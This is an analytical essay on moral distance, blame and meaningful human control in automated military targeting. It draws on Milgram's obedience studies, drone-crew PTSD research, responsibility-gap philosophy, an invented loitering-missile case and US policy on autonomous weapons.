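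The dog is memorable but weak evidence, because Cummings doesn't report that planners who saw it made different decisions. Cummings writes that the designers chose the dog, but they may have just left it switched on, since Microsoft's office software of that period included a cartoon dog among its standard helpers. That would still show that nobody had asked whether it belonged there.

The other example is APACHE, a hospital system that estimates when further treatment would be futile. Its designers meant it as one opinion for doctors to consider before they withdraw life support. Cummings describes how, if the advice keeps turning out right, overworked staff could start to use it as a rule of thumb and then as the default. A doctor can then feel that the computer made the decision. This would be a particularly bad default because APACHE predicts well for groups of patients, not for individuals.

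Cummings doesn't cite a hospital where this happened, so APACHE illustrates the worry without confirming it. The example also shows how broad the term "moral buffer" is. The doctor may be standing beside the patient, so any buffering comes from the computer's record of being right rather than from physical distance. With the dog, it comes from the tone of the display, and a more solemn tone wouldn't keep a doctor from deferring to APACHE.

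### Milgram's shocks

Cummings bases the argument about distance partly on Stanley Milgram's experiments at Yale in 1961 and 1962. An experimenter told volunteers to give another person increasingly strong electric shocks for wrong answers. The victim was an actor and the shocks were fake. Cummings writes that 70% of the volunteers refused when the victim was in sight, compared with 35% when the victim was remote.

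*Meta-Milgram* (Haslam, Loughnan and Perry, 2014) collects the results of nearly all the versions Milgram ran of his obedience experiment. These versions are the most relevant here.

| Situation | Went on to the highest shock | Stopped earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Victim in another room, no cries | 26 of 40 | 35% |
| Victim in another room, screams audible | 25 of 40 | 38% |
| Victim in the same room | 16 of 40 | 60% |
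| Volunteer holds the victim's hand to the shock plate | 12 of 40 | 70% |
| Somebody else gives the shocks | 37 of 40 | 8% |
| Volunteer chooses how strong the shocks are | 1 of 40 | 98% |
| Two fellow volunteers (actors) refuse to go on | 4 of 40 | 90% |

The 70% figure comes from the version in which volunteers had to force the victim's hand onto the plate. When the victim was only in the same room, 60% stopped. The comparison should therefore be between 60% and 35%, a gap of 25 percentage points rather than 35. The lecture slides contain the same mistake.

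A gap of 25 points is still large, and a recent experiment supports it. The Polish psychologists Dariusz Doliński and Tomasz Grzyb ran a milder version with 160 people, stopping at the tenth command. *Authority's physical proximity means greater obedience* (Medical Xpress, 2024) reports that 57 of 80 people obeyed every command with the victim in the room, and 70 of 80 with the victim elsewhere. The experimenter's presence mattered nearly as much: 69 of 80 obeyed fully with the experimenter in the room, and 59 of 80 without. A commander's presence may therefore weaken a weapon operator's restraint almost as much as physical separation from the victim does.

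Cummings leaves out the Milgram results that most closely resemble modern targeting. When volunteers only read out the questions and somebody else gave the shocks, nearly all of them continued to the end. An analyst who passes a target to the next person in Maven has a similar job. When volunteers could choose the shock strength themselves, only one in 40 chose the maximum, although the victim was in another room. This suggests that distance did not make people cruel unless somebody also told them to go on.

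That fits poorly with the prediction about officers who have the authority to choose. In Milgram's experiments, volunteers who were free to choose did almost no harm. But those volunteers had no reason of their own to hurt anyone, whereas an officer has a mission and a list of targets, and so has less freedom than it seems.

Cummings's argument would fit Milgram's view that obedient people came to see themselves as instruments of the experimenter and stopped feeling fully responsible, but *Participant concerns for the Learner in a Virtual Reality replication* describes that explanation as "increasingly unconvincing". Doliński and Grzyb prefer the explanation that volunteers want neither to hurt the victim nor to let the experimenter down, and tend to side with whoever is nearer. An experiment from October 2025, *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner*,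 suggests that people obey less readily if they have taught the victim than if they have only tested him. If that holds for weapons, an operator who has watched a village for weeks might hesitate more to attack it than one who only receives its coordinates.

These findings depend on the volunteers having believed the shocks were real. Haslam and colleagues note that many apparently had doubts, and that the experimenter often pressed them harder than the published script allowed. Volunteers probably found it easier to suspect a trick when the victim was behind a wall. If so, disbelief explains some of the apparent effect of distance.

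### Grossman and the evidence on distance

Grossman's evidence is weaker than Milgram's. The chart that Cummings reproduces ranks weapons from knives to bombers, but its axes have no numbers, only labels running from "close" to "far" and from "low" to "high". Much of the case for a deep human resistance to killing goes back to S.L.A. Marshall, a US Army historian who claimed that no more than 15 to 20% of soldiers fired their weapons in combat in the Second World War. Historians have found no statistics in Marshall's surviving notebooks that could have produced this figure. *S.L.A. Marshall and the Ratio of Fire* (Engen, 2011) argues from Canadian experience that applying the figure to soldiers in general is premature. In questionnaires filled in soon after combat, Canadian infantry officers complained that men fired too much.

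This weakens the claim that people are born with a strong resistance to killing. It is less of a problem for the claim that distance makes killing easier, which could be true even if the resistance comes from upbringing. But the low rate of refusal at long range has another possible explanation. Bomber and artillery crews work in teams, so their comrades would notice a refusal at once, while a rifleman alone in a ditch can aim high without anyone knowing.

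Abraham Rutchick and colleagues gave 317 students ten ladybugs each and asked them to kill at least two in a grinding machine. The students didn't know the machine was harmless. Pacific Standard's *Physical Remoteness Makes Killing Easier* reports that students who worked the machine over a video link chose to kill more than those sitting two feet from it. Those who thought it was on the other side of the country did not choose to kill significantly more than those who thought it was in the same building. Cummings emphasizes the Tomahawk missile's 1,000-mile range, but if these results also apply to killing people, working through a screen has much more effect than distance.

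*Physical distance shapes moral choices in sacrificial dilemmas* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2026) describes an experiment that isolated distance even more strictly. In it, 46 people faced imaginary emergencies in which pulling a lever would kill one person and save five. Only the victim's apparent distance varied. When the victim was farther away, participants were more willing to sacrifice them, and guilt and similar emotions were weaker. It is debatable whether this is worse judgement, since each sacrifice saved a net four lives. A commander who accepts three civilian deaths to destroy a missile launcher is making the same kind of trade, and the danger is that distance makes those deaths easier to accept, even though the launcher is no more important.

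A display setting can affect behavior by itself. Nautilus' *How We're Becoming Bigger Jerks Online* describes three experiments in which people divided money with a partner and kept more of it when the screen blurred the partner's face, even during a live video call. Keeping a few extra dollars is very different from firing a missile, but these experiments are closer to the evidence Cummings needs than the cartoon dog is, because people behaved worse when only the picture changed.

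### Would people blame the computer?

Cummings cites interviews with 29 male computer science students to support the claim that people credit computers with agency. Friedman and Millett (1995), in *It's the Computer's Fault*, found that 83% of the students thought computers could make decisions or have intentions. Only about 21%, or roughly six students, consistently blamed the computer when asked about one computer error that gave a cancer patient too much radiation and another that rejected a qualified job applicant.

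Only six students held computers responsible, although Cummings's statement that "these educated individuals" hold them at least partially responsible suggests that most did. Even those six may have meant something mild. When students blamed the computer, they nearly always explained that it had taken part in the events that led to the harm, which is close to blaming ice for a car crash. When they blamed people, they mostly said that those people had fallen below a reasonable standard, for instance through negligence.

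The students were also judging strangers' mistakes in invented cases. An officer who has just killed the wrong people has a much stronger motive to blame the computer, so the interviews could understate the problem as easily as overstate it. Skitka's finding is more relevant because the participants were judging their own work. Those who felt that the automated aid had taken over responsibility made more errors. But this is a correlation, and inattentive people may both make errors and prefer to think that the computer was in charge.

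### What drone crews report

Some drone crew members develop post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), even though they work in safety, sometimes thousands of miles from the people they kill. This suggests that screens do not reliably protect people from feeling responsible.

| Group | Share with PTSD | How researchers counted |
|---|---|---|
| US Army drone operators, 2012–2014 | 3.26% | Diagnosis |
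| Other enlisted US soldiers, same years | 6.87% | Diagnosis |
| About 1,000 US Air Force drone operators | 4.3% | Moderate to severe PTSD |
| 715 Air Force drone personnel who had seen a traumatic event live | 6.15% | Symptoms in an online survey |
| US troops returning from deployment | 10–18% | Typical diagnosis rate |

The two Army figures come from Nelson, Wilson and Kurina's *Post-Traumatic Stress Disorder Among U.S. Army Drone Operators* (2022). After adjusting for age, combat experience and other differences, they found that drone operators were 34% less likely to receive a diagnosis at any given time. Many Army operators only do reconnaissance, though. The 4.3% and the range for returning troops come from Live Science's *Drone Pilots Suffer PTSD Just Like Those in Combat*, although these numbers contradict the headline. The groups and methods differ too much for a strict ranking,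 but drone crews seem to suffer less PTSD than troops in combat.

PTSD is also a poor measure of responsibility, since people can get it from watching something terrible that they had no part in. But in the survey behind the 6.15%, *Combat and operational risk factors for post-traumatic stress disorder symptom criteria* (2019), crew members were more likely to meet the criteria the more often they had felt shared responsibility for the injury or death of bystanders. At least some people who work through a screen do feel responsible, strongly enough to harm their health.

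Moral injury, the lasting distress of having done or witnessed something that violates one's own values, is the closer concept. *Application of unmanned aerial vehicles in modern battlefields* (Xue, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports more guilt and shame among crews who carry out strikes than among those who only watch, although the two groups' PTSD rates may not differ. This review by Chinese military doctors needs some caution, because it gives the rate in Nelson's study as 8.2%.

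In the Special Operations Association of America's *Mental Health in the Age of Remote Warfare*, Tanner Yackley, who operated the camera on a Reaper drone, describes why the work is hard. He would watch a man play with his children, hug his wife and feed his goats, then see him walk to another compound and build a bomb. The order to strike could come next. The association represents veterans and wants more support for drone crews, so it had reason to pick a dramatic case. The US defence act for 2026 orders a study of these crews' mental health, including moral injury, which should eventually provide better numbers.

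The distress of drone crews does not refute Cummings, because their screens differ greatly from the one in the Tomahawk experiments. Drone crews watch people for hours in high definition and often see the bodies afterwards, while the Tomahawk operator sees a target's name and priority. The crews' distress suggests that whether a screen creates a moral buffer or removes one depends on what it shows. However, this distress often comes after the strike, and Cummings was worried about the decision before it. A crew member can approve a strike too lightly and still be distressed by it later.

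### The case for distance

Distance may also improve judgement, because people who are not in danger have less reason to panic. The crew of the Sides, which was outside the gunfight, correctly saw that the airliner was climbing when the Vincennes crew did not. If the Patriot battery that shot down the Tornado had been unmanned, an operator in another country could have waited to see what the supposed missile did next, risking only equipment.

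That benefit depends on commanders letting the remote operator wait. It also shrinks when the operator is protecting troops on the ground, because the operator can be afraid for them. Operators can also get angry at what they see on screen. Yackley says that "what the people were doing to each other" stayed with him most, more than the aftermath of a missile strike.

Calm people can also kill carelessly. The officer who spent 20 seconds on each name from Lavender was in no immediate danger but still worked quickly. *Crimes of Dispassion*, an article on autonomous weapons and systematic killing, cites the philosopher Günther Anders as an early voice on this danger. Anders feared that people could serve "like screws in a machine" in actions whose effects they could not imagine and would not approve of if they could.

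So distance probably helps most to prevent mistakes made out of fear, and does little to prevent those caused by an outdated target list. The reviewers who missed the school in Minab were hardly panicking, and more detachment would not have helped them notice the playground.

### Remedies and what they cost

The best direct evidence supports making people justify their decisions. In 2000 Skitka, Mosier and Burdick required participants in simulated flights to explain their strategies and results. According to Cummings's summary, these participants missed fewer events, followed fewer wrong instructions and performed better overall. The researchers counted errors rather than measuring feelings of responsibility, but potential victims would care about having fewer errors.

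The main drawback of requiring officers to explain their decisions is the time it takes. Writing for two minutes about each of the roughly 450 targets a day in Iran would have taken 15 hours of staff time daily, which a large command could spare. A Patriot crew with ten seconds to decide can't write anything, but it could explain its decision afterwards, and knowing that it will have to might make it more careful. The requirement has to apply equally to firing and to holding fire, or a tired officer will pick whichever needs no explanation.

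Cummings also proposes involving as few people as possible in each decision, to reduce social loafing. Milgram's results partly support this, since nearly everyone carried on when somebody else gave the shocks. But when two fellow volunteers refused to continue, only four of 40 people went to the end, so removing people from a decision also removes those who might object. Skitka's follow-up found no benefit from adding a second crew member to watch the same display. It may be better to name one person who decides and give somebody else separate information and the right to say no. That costs an extra salary, and the safeguard is lost if the objector's post is the first to be cut when budgets shrink, as happened to most of Central Command's civilian-harm team.

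Friedman and Millett suggest that a system should make clear to users that a person, not the computer, is responsible for the consequences. A targeting program could replace "approve" with "I authorise this attack" and the officer's name. This change would be easy to make, but the word "Verify" on Skitka's screens made no significant difference, and people who click the same sentence eighty times an hour will stop reading it.

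Designers can also easily make an interface more sober by dropping the cartoon dog, the cheerful sounds and anything that looks like a score. They should not make it unpleasant or awkward in the hope that users will take it more seriously. The awkward display on the Vincennes helped nobody. Information about a target should be as easy to read as possible, and any deliberate obstacle should be on the firing button.

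A deliberate pause is one such obstacle. Cummings warns designers to be careful with interfaces that demand a very quick decision, and a forced delay of 30 seconds would be the crudest remedy. That delay could be fatal when the target is a ballistic missile, but it would do almost no harm when the target is a building, unless friendly troops are under fire from it. Even so, a pause may not restore the strength of feeling that distance takes away. In the 2026 report on imaginary emergencies, people took about as long to decide when the victim was far away as when the victim was near, but they differed in how strongly they felt. Spending 30 seconds looking at the same target number would probably change few minds, though spending them with a recent picture of the building might change some.

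Showing users the likely human consequences addresses Cummings's worry most directly, but it also has the most serious drawbacks. The experiments with blurred faces and nearby victims suggest that seeing people matters, but the effect has limits. Milgram's volunteers were about as obedient when they could hear screams as when they couldn't, and the participants who killed ladybugs did so despite having a live video link. Such a display can also harm the operator, because the feeling of shared responsibility it is meant to encourage was associated with PTSD symptoms in the Air Force survey.

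Designers can reduce that harm by choosing what to show and when. Before a strike, the operator needs to know how many people are probably in the building, whether any are children, and how old the information is. Close-up footage of the dead comes too late to change the decision. Somebody has to examine it to learn whether the strike went wrong, but the same operator doesn't have to watch it repeatedly, which Xue and colleagues link to moral injury. In the Air Force survey, people who worked 51 hours or more a week were more likely to meet the criteria for PTSD. Shorter weeks would require more crews, but they might spare operators some of the strain without hiding the people they are about to kill.

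## Who is responsible: human control during use or certification beforehand

Someone has to determine who is responsible for the deaths in a strike, regardless of how the operator feels afterward. This is harder when a person chose the target and the weapon controlled the rest of the attack, as in the following hypothetical case.

A missile is circling near a town when a rocket launcher drives in and parks under netting opposite a bakery. The commander orders an attack. The operator looks at a picture taken four minutes earlier, sees an empty street and redirects the missile. The missile plans its own route, then circles until it has a clear view of the launcher. Eleven minutes after the order, the launcher's crew pull off the netting and the missile attacks. By then the bakery has opened, and the blast kills nine people queuing outside.

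| | Knew | Did not know | Could have done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | The street was empty in the last picture | That the missile might wait, or that the bakery was about to open | Asked for a newer picture, or called off the attack during the wait |
| Commander | When the bakery opened | That the missile might wait | Set a time limit, or barred attacks in that street |
| Designer | That the missile waits for a clear view while the display reads "attacking" | Where the military would use it | Shown the wait on the display, or limited it |
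| Purchasing authority | That every test took place on an empty range | How the missile behaves near people | Demanded tests in a mock town, or approved the missile for open country only |

The radio link worked throughout, but the operator saw the word "attacking" and moved on to another task. The designer knew that the missile might wait, and the commander knew that people would soon be in the street, but nobody knew both facts.

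### The responsibility gap

A responsibility gap arises when a machine makes the decisive choice and it would be unfair to hold any person responsible for the harm. In *The responsibility gap*, Matthias (2004) starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they control, meaning that they know the relevant facts and can choose what to do. With ordinary machines, the operating manual determines who has control. Someone who burns down their house with a candle is responsible for the fire, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes.

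Machines that keep learning during use don't fit this arrangement. Matthias imagines a Mars rover that remembers which kinds of ground were easy to cross, and then drives into a hole because of what it has learned. The operator didn't command it to do that. The programmer can say that the method was sound and that the rover acted on experience it gained after landing. Errors are part of learning by trial and error, so they can't all count as defects.

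The missile in the invented case learned nothing in flight and did what its designer intended, so it leaves no gap of this kind. The people involved could have learned what they needed to know by talking to one another. Matthias's argument applies better to a weapon that keeps changing its behaviour in combat, and it is a good reason not to buy such a weapon.

The philosopher Robert Sparrow applied the problem to war. Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, describes an aircraft run by artificial intelligence that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons to surrender. There are three candidates for the blame, and Sparrow rejects them all:

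- The programmer may have warned buyers that the weapon could attack the wrong targets, and cannot predict the choices of a machine that learns. Sparrow compares this to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.
- The commander took a risk, as with artillery shells that may land off target. But the more the weapon really chooses for itself, the less fair it is to hold the commander responsible for its choice.
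- The machine cannot suffer, so nobody can punish it.

Sparrow thinks that a war can be just only if somebody can answer for the deaths in it, because anything less treats the enemy "like vermin". He concludes that using such weapons would be unethical, but his claim is about future machines. He accepted that the autonomous weapons of 2007 were morally much like other long-range weapons, and the missile in the invented case would probably fall into that group too. But he warned that human approval might not solve the problem if the approver relies on an AI to identify the target. The officers who approve targets in Maven are in roughly that position.

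*No Such Thing as Killer Robots* calls Sparrow's argument flawed and denies that autonomous weapons are wrong in principle. It is odd to treat a machine's choices as real enough to excuse its commander but not real enough to make the machine answerable. Sparrow would reply that child soldiers also make choices their commanders don't control, yet are too young to bear full responsibility. But if a commander sent armed children into a village, most people would blame the commander for what the children did there, and the same reasoning would apply to someone who sent an unpredictable machine.

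Other critics agree with Sparrow that somebody must answer for each death, and propose ways to ensure that someone does. Champagne and Tonkens suggest in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare* that a person of high enough standing could accept "blank check" responsibility for whatever the machine does. Schulzke proposes in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility* that responsibility be shared across the military chain of command.

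If a general had signed a blank check for the missile, the families of the nine dead would know who was responsible, and the general would have had a reason to ask where the tests took place. But signing would not have informed the general about the bakery, and it becomes a formality if signatories are never punished. Schulzke's approach fits the case better, because each officer failed to do something within their power. However, dividing the blame could leave each of them with only a mild reprimand. A designer who works for a private company is also outside the chain of command.

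Soldiers already take responsibility for decisions based on other people's mistakes. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) recalls leading a US Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan in 2009. Radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team all pointed to the same conclusion, and Ramos gave the authorisation to fire. The shots hit the wrong place, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos told the commander at once that the decision and the responsibility were his. Bad information therefore doesn't create a responsibility gap by itself. But Ramos had worked with those snipers and had some idea how far to trust them, whereas an operator may not know how far to trust a missile's software.

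### The moral crumple zone

The opposite danger is that the wrong person gets the blame. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) argues that the operator of an automated system can absorb the blame for a failure and so protect the technology's reputation, much as the front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the driver.

One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors and the autopilot disconnected, leaving control to pilots who had spent most of their careers monitoring it. One of them pulled the nose up until the aircraft stalled. The angle became so extreme that the computer rejected the reading as invalid, and the stall warning stopped. Lowering the nose was the right response, but whenever a pilot did so, the warning came back. American headlines focused on the pilots, although Airbus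 had already recognised the icing problem and begun replacing the sensors on other aircraft.

Elish thinks the way regulators certify autopilots helps put pilots in this position. An autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If the handover then goes wrong, the pilot is, by that standard, the only part of the system that can have malfunctioned.

Blame does not always fall on the operator. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a computerised radiation machine, gave patients massive overdoses while indicating to the technician that it had delivered no dose. The press and the lawsuits blamed the machine and its manufacturer. Elish points out that the technician had no way to see the fault, and that the accidents became public almost two years after the first one, when investigators had already worked for months.

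The operator who redirected the missile is in a worse position than the Therac-25 technician because the operator had a working abort button and eleven minutes to press it. The first news reports would probably lead with that. The Patriot tactical director was nearly held responsible in the same way when an Army board wanted to reprimand the director for not stopping a missile in flight.

Elish writes about public blame in the United States and doesn't claim that operators are innocent. The Air France pilot pulled the nose up, and the hypothetical operator accepted an old picture. A fair test is whether a competent person with the same screen and the same time would have acted differently. Many would have asked for a newer picture, but few would have guessed that "attacking" meant "waiting". Most of the blame for the missed chance to abort therefore belongs to the designer. Requiring a named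 human operator for every weapon would close the responsibility gap on paper, but in this case the blame would fall on the person who knew least.

### Tracking and tracing

Many people hope to avoid both dangers by requiring "meaningful human control", a phrase the disarmament group Article 36 coined. UNIDIR's *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2014) notes that people use it in incompatible ways. Some want a person to make every decision to attack, while others think a reliable, predictable design provides enough control.

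In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, the philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) replaced the slogan "meaningful human control" with two conditions, neither of which requires a person to be nearby or to act at the last moment.

Tracking means that the system responds to the relevant human reasons and to the facts that bear on them. If a commander doesn't want to attack when children are at the target, the system has to correctly detect whether children are there and change its behaviour accordingly. It also has to do this for the right reason. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven mention an image classifier that separated wolves from huskies almost perfectly, but researchers found that it relied on snow in the background and would have classified a husky in the snow as a wolf.

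The missile in the invented case fails this test because it would have attacked at the same moment whether the street was empty or full. It responded only to its view of the launcher.

Tracing requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand both what it can do and that others may rightly blame them for its effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but assume that its use is the commanders' business, and commanders who accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. The designer and commander in the invented case are in the same position, so the missile fails on tracing as well.

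These conditions place fairly specific demands on an interface. For tracking, the operator needs a way to give the weapon the reasons that matter, such as "not after 05:50" or "not if anyone is within 100 metres". The display also has to show which of these the weapon cannot act on. If it can't detect people, somebody else has to watch for them, with a live picture and a working abort button. For tracing, the screen should show before launch what the weapon may do next, including how long it might wait, and the person who confirms the order should be trained to understand it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven think that users have a duty to check whether a system will let them do what they ought to do, and that designers have a duty to make this check possible.

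Even with a good interface, a commander may have too much to assess. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven quote a list by Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor, of what a general should consider before using an autonomous weapon. The list includes the weapon's accuracy, its ability to follow the law in that place, whether staff could switch it off immediately, and whether the enemy could hack it. Few generals could assess all this themselves, so they would have to trust other people's tests, which makes testing part of human control.

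An attack can also meet the two conditions without being ethical. A commander who knows that a weapon can't tell civilians from soldiers, and uses it anyway to gain an advantage, can satisfy both. The attack would be a crime, but it would be clear whom to prosecute. If the reports from Zaporizhzhia are right, the Russians who sent a drone to a city gas station may have had meaningful control in this sense.

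### Rules that vary with mission, place and task

Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems "Meaningful"?*, doubt that a single standard can suit both a gun that shoots down incoming rockets and a drone that searches a town for targets. They use five levels of control, adapted from the roboticist Noel Sharkey, with L1 giving people the most control. States would have to agree internationally on any exception to L1 and L2.

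| Level | Who decides | When it would be acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | A person selects the target and starts the attack | Normally |
| L2 | Software suggests targets and a person chooses | Normally |
| L3 | Software selects and a person must approve | For targets planned in advance, or in places without civilians, such as the high seas |
| L4 | Software selects and attacks unless a person vetoes it | For purely defensive weapons, such as those that stop incoming rockets |
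| L5 | Software selects and attacks alone | Only within limits of area and time so tight that the choice is really the operator's |

The required level of human control depends on the mission, where it takes place and how the weapon works. Weapons that loiter, learn or operate in swarms are harder to predict, so they need more control.

Britain's Brimstone missile is their borderline case. An operator could mark out a box on the ground and leave the missile to find vehicles inside it. The missile couldn't loiter, so an operator would fire it only if the box probably contained vehicles. But this version did not fit the British rules of engagement in Afghanistan, and in 2007 the Royal Air Force asked for a modification that let a person pick the target with a laser.

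In the invented case, the target was unplanned, the place was a town and the weapon could loiter, so the rules would require L1 or L2. The operator selected the launcher and ordered the attack, which appears to meet that requirement, but the timing of the strike was left to the missile. The levels don't specify how long a weapon may wait before the human decision is out of date. A time limit, or a second confirmation after two minutes, would make the rule much more useful.

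A rule based on target type also can't protect people when the machine gets the type wrong, as happened in the Patriot shootdowns.

Amoroso and Tamburrini also want operators to have understandable information about what the software is processing and why it suggests an attack. They acknowledge that the neural networks of the time couldn't provide this, and they would have barred the use of weapons that couldn't. In the invented case, a very simple explanation would have been enough: "Waiting for a clear view. Maximum wait: 20 minutes."

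### Certification instead of last-second control

In *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Technology and Society, 2019), Cummings argues that human control in the last seconds is often the least meaningful kind, because people decide under stress and with too little information. Cummings instead proposes "meaningful human certification", which would put the effort much earlier, and explains the idea using two mistakes made with conventional weapons.

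In May 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, a US aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three journalists and injuring more than 20 people. The intended target was a supply warehouse about 500 yards away. The CIA had provided the wrong coordinates, partly because of faulty maps, and the review process missed the error. The pilot's job in such a mission is mainly to get the bomb to its release point, so the people who approved the target had far more control over what was hit than the pilot did.

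In April 1994, two US Army Black Hawk helicopters were carrying American, French, British and Turkish commanders and Kurdish personnel across northern Iraq. The pilots of two US F-15s had full control over whether to fire, but they mistook the helicopters for Iraqi ones and shot them down, killing all 26 people on board. A crew member on a US radar aircraft had cleared the helicopters to enter the area, but the colleague on the same aircraft who was talking to the fighters did not know this. One investigation counted 130 human errors.

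Cummings therefore proposes two kinds of certification. Senior officials would certify the target and the conditions for attacking it. Tests would also have to prove that the weapon identifies targets, responds to surprises and follows the rules of engagement significantly better than people do in similar circumstances. Cummings thought the Tomahawk already met this standard for buildings and other well-mapped targets. If a weapon could ever meet it for moving targets, Cummings thinks militaries would be obliged to use it.

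The Belgrade and Black Hawk cases support the criticism of last-second control better than they support certification beforehand. The target in Belgrade had gone through the kind of advance approval that Cummings wants to rely on. The school in Minab was also a fixed building that people had reviewed several times. Cummings accepts that such mistakes happen but says that accountability for them is clear. Yet almost nine months after the Minab strike, the Pentagon had still not released its findings. In the Black Hawk case, a certified machine would also have needed information showing that the helicopters had permission to be there.

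Cummings is right that ten seconds is often too little for a meaningful decision, but goes too far in calling meaningful human control "illusory". The operator in the invented example was in no danger and had eleven minutes. A live picture and a display that wasn't misleading would probably have been enough to save the people outside the bakery. A weapon can also be certified beforehand and still give its operator a late chance to abort.

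### Machine vision since 2019

In 2019 Cummings thought weapons relying on machine learning to recognise moving targets were far from ready. One illustration showed an image-recognition program mislabelling a school bus, a motor scooter and a fire engine in unusual positions, such as on their sides. Cummings wrote that no offensive autonomous weapon was in use on a changing battlefield.

Both sides in Ukraine have drones that recognise vehicles by themselves, and Russia has very probably used some that pick their own targets. But such weapons can be good enough to use without being better than people. The Ukrainian trial of guidance during the last stretch of flight, for example, did not test whether the software could tell an armoured vehicle from an ambulance.

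GCSP's *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us about Incorporating AI into Weapons* (2026) warns that newer kinds of AI can hallucinate, handle uncertainty poorly and contain hidden faults, and calls for rigorous testing rather than outright bans. Cummings (2025) goes further in *Prohibiting Generative AI in any Form of Weapon Control*, proposing to bar generative AI, the technology behind chatbots, from controlling or guiding any weapon until researchers can model and predict its hallucinations. This is stricter than the 2019 position but follows from it, since nobody can certify a weapon without knowing when it will fail.

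### Ending manufacturers' immunity

According to Cummings, the United States protects weapons manufacturers from liability for accidents on the battlefield. Cummings wants to end this protection, especially for autonomous weapons, so that industry and the military share the burden of proving that a weapon is safe.

In the invented case, this would put pressure on the party best placed to fix the display. Adding a line that reads "waiting" costs little, but a company that never pays for accidents has little reason to look for such faults. But the change might not achieve much by itself. Relatives of people killed in a foreign war may never get a hearing in an American court. A company could also mention the wait on page 400 of the manual and argue that the buyer had accepted the risk. Sparrow thinks a clear warning shifts responsibility to the people who use the weapon. Liability would therefore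 have to depend on whether an operator could realistically have known about the danger, as well as whether the manual mentioned it.

### Can a test foresee the battlefield?

Proving that a weapon rarely makes mistakes takes many tests. If it makes no mistakes in n independent trials, testers can be 95% confident that its true error rate is below about 3/n. To show that Patriot would shoot down fewer than one friendly aircraft in 20,000 flights, roughly its record in 2003, they would need about 60,000 friendly flights without a mistake. Simulations can provide that many flights, but they cover only the situations that someone thought to simulate.

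Ramos thinks that more data will not solve this for ground combat. A child crouching by a road could be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb, and soldiers judge which from context and behaviour. Enemies also disguise themselves. Ramos accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, where there is less to misidentify. The street example persuasively shows how hard the task is. But by Ramos's own account, an elite platoon with every advantage got it wrong, so the example doesn't prove that machines can never do the task better than tired, frightened people.

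A more practical answer is to certify weapons for particular conditions. ARI proposes a standard document for each system, listing its tests, training data, known failures and appropriate uses. Buyers would see it before awarding a contract. In the invented case, the document would have shown that nobody had tested the missile near people, and the purchasing authority could have restricted it to open country. But UNIDIR points out that militaries have always used weapons in places and for purposes their designers didn't intend. The restriction would be safer if the missile could not operate outside the approved area, although commanders in trouble would want a way to override it.

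Elish's account of autopilots suggests that testers should also certify the weapon, the display and the operator together. They could have trained operators use the real screen, let people walk into the target area during the wait, and count how many operators call off the attack. The missile in the invented case might fail this test even if it passed every test of accuracy.

### The dignity objection

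Some people would reject even a weapon that passed every test. Amoroso and Tamburrini hold that decisions about human life belong to people, because a machine's victims have no fellow human being to appeal to. Sparrow (2016) argues in *Robots and respect* that using autonomous weapons fails to show respect for enemy soldiers.

A reply in the same journal, *Robots and Respect: A Response to Robert Sparrow* (2016), calls the difference between these weapons and accepted ones illusory. Someone killed by a shell fired from 20 kilometres away had no chance to appeal to anyone either. Defenders of the objection can answer that at least a person decided to fire the shell at that place. They can also condemn some older weapons on the same grounds, as Sparrow does with anti-personnel mines.

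Cummings argues that if people are likely to make more mistakes than a certified weapon, using the weapon may be more ethical because it would kill fewer people by mistake. For example, if a thousand attacks would wrongly kill 30 civilians when people make the decisions and 10 when the weapon does, anyone who prefers human decisions has to explain why they are worth 20 more deaths. Most of the 30 would have had no chance to appeal to anyone, even with people making the decisions.

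The objection is more convincing for soldiers who are trying to surrender. They need someone who can recognise that they are surrendering and decide to spare them, and soldiers facing the drones near Bakhmut apparently had no such chance. A weapon that reliably recognised surrender would address part of this concern, but some people would still find it degrading to have to convince a machine.

In the invented case, a person decided to attack the launcher, but nobody decided whether destroying it was worth the lives of nine people in a bread queue, because nobody who could have stopped the missile knew they were there. An operator with a live picture could have made that decision. A certified missile might have turned away by itself, which would have saved the nine people but would not satisfy those who think only a person should weigh their lives.

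## What the US directive and the UN draft text require of interfaces

In the invented missile case, a display that read "waiting" instead of "attacking" might have saved the people outside the bakery. Two official documents contain rules relevant to such a display. US Directive 3000.09 is a policy that the Pentagon must follow when it develops, buys and uses weapons. The other document, which government experts negotiated at the United Nations in Geneva, is so far not binding on anyone. Neither contains the phrase "meaningful human control".

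### What the Pentagon requires

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) replaced a directive from 2012. It covers autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further action by an operator, and semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only what an operator has selected. It requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

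The directive doesn't define "appropriate". Leaving the word open may make sense, since a crew facing a ballistic missile has less time for judgement than an officer planning a strike on a bridge. But an inspector can't judge whether a weapon complies until someone specifies the standard for that weapon, such as "The operator decides whether the aircraft is hostile, with at least 30 seconds and the flight history on screen." A commander may also exercise enough judgement before launch by setting an area and a time limit.

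Interfaces must be readily understandable to trained operators and give them transparent feedback on the weapon's status and clear procedures for switching functions on and off.

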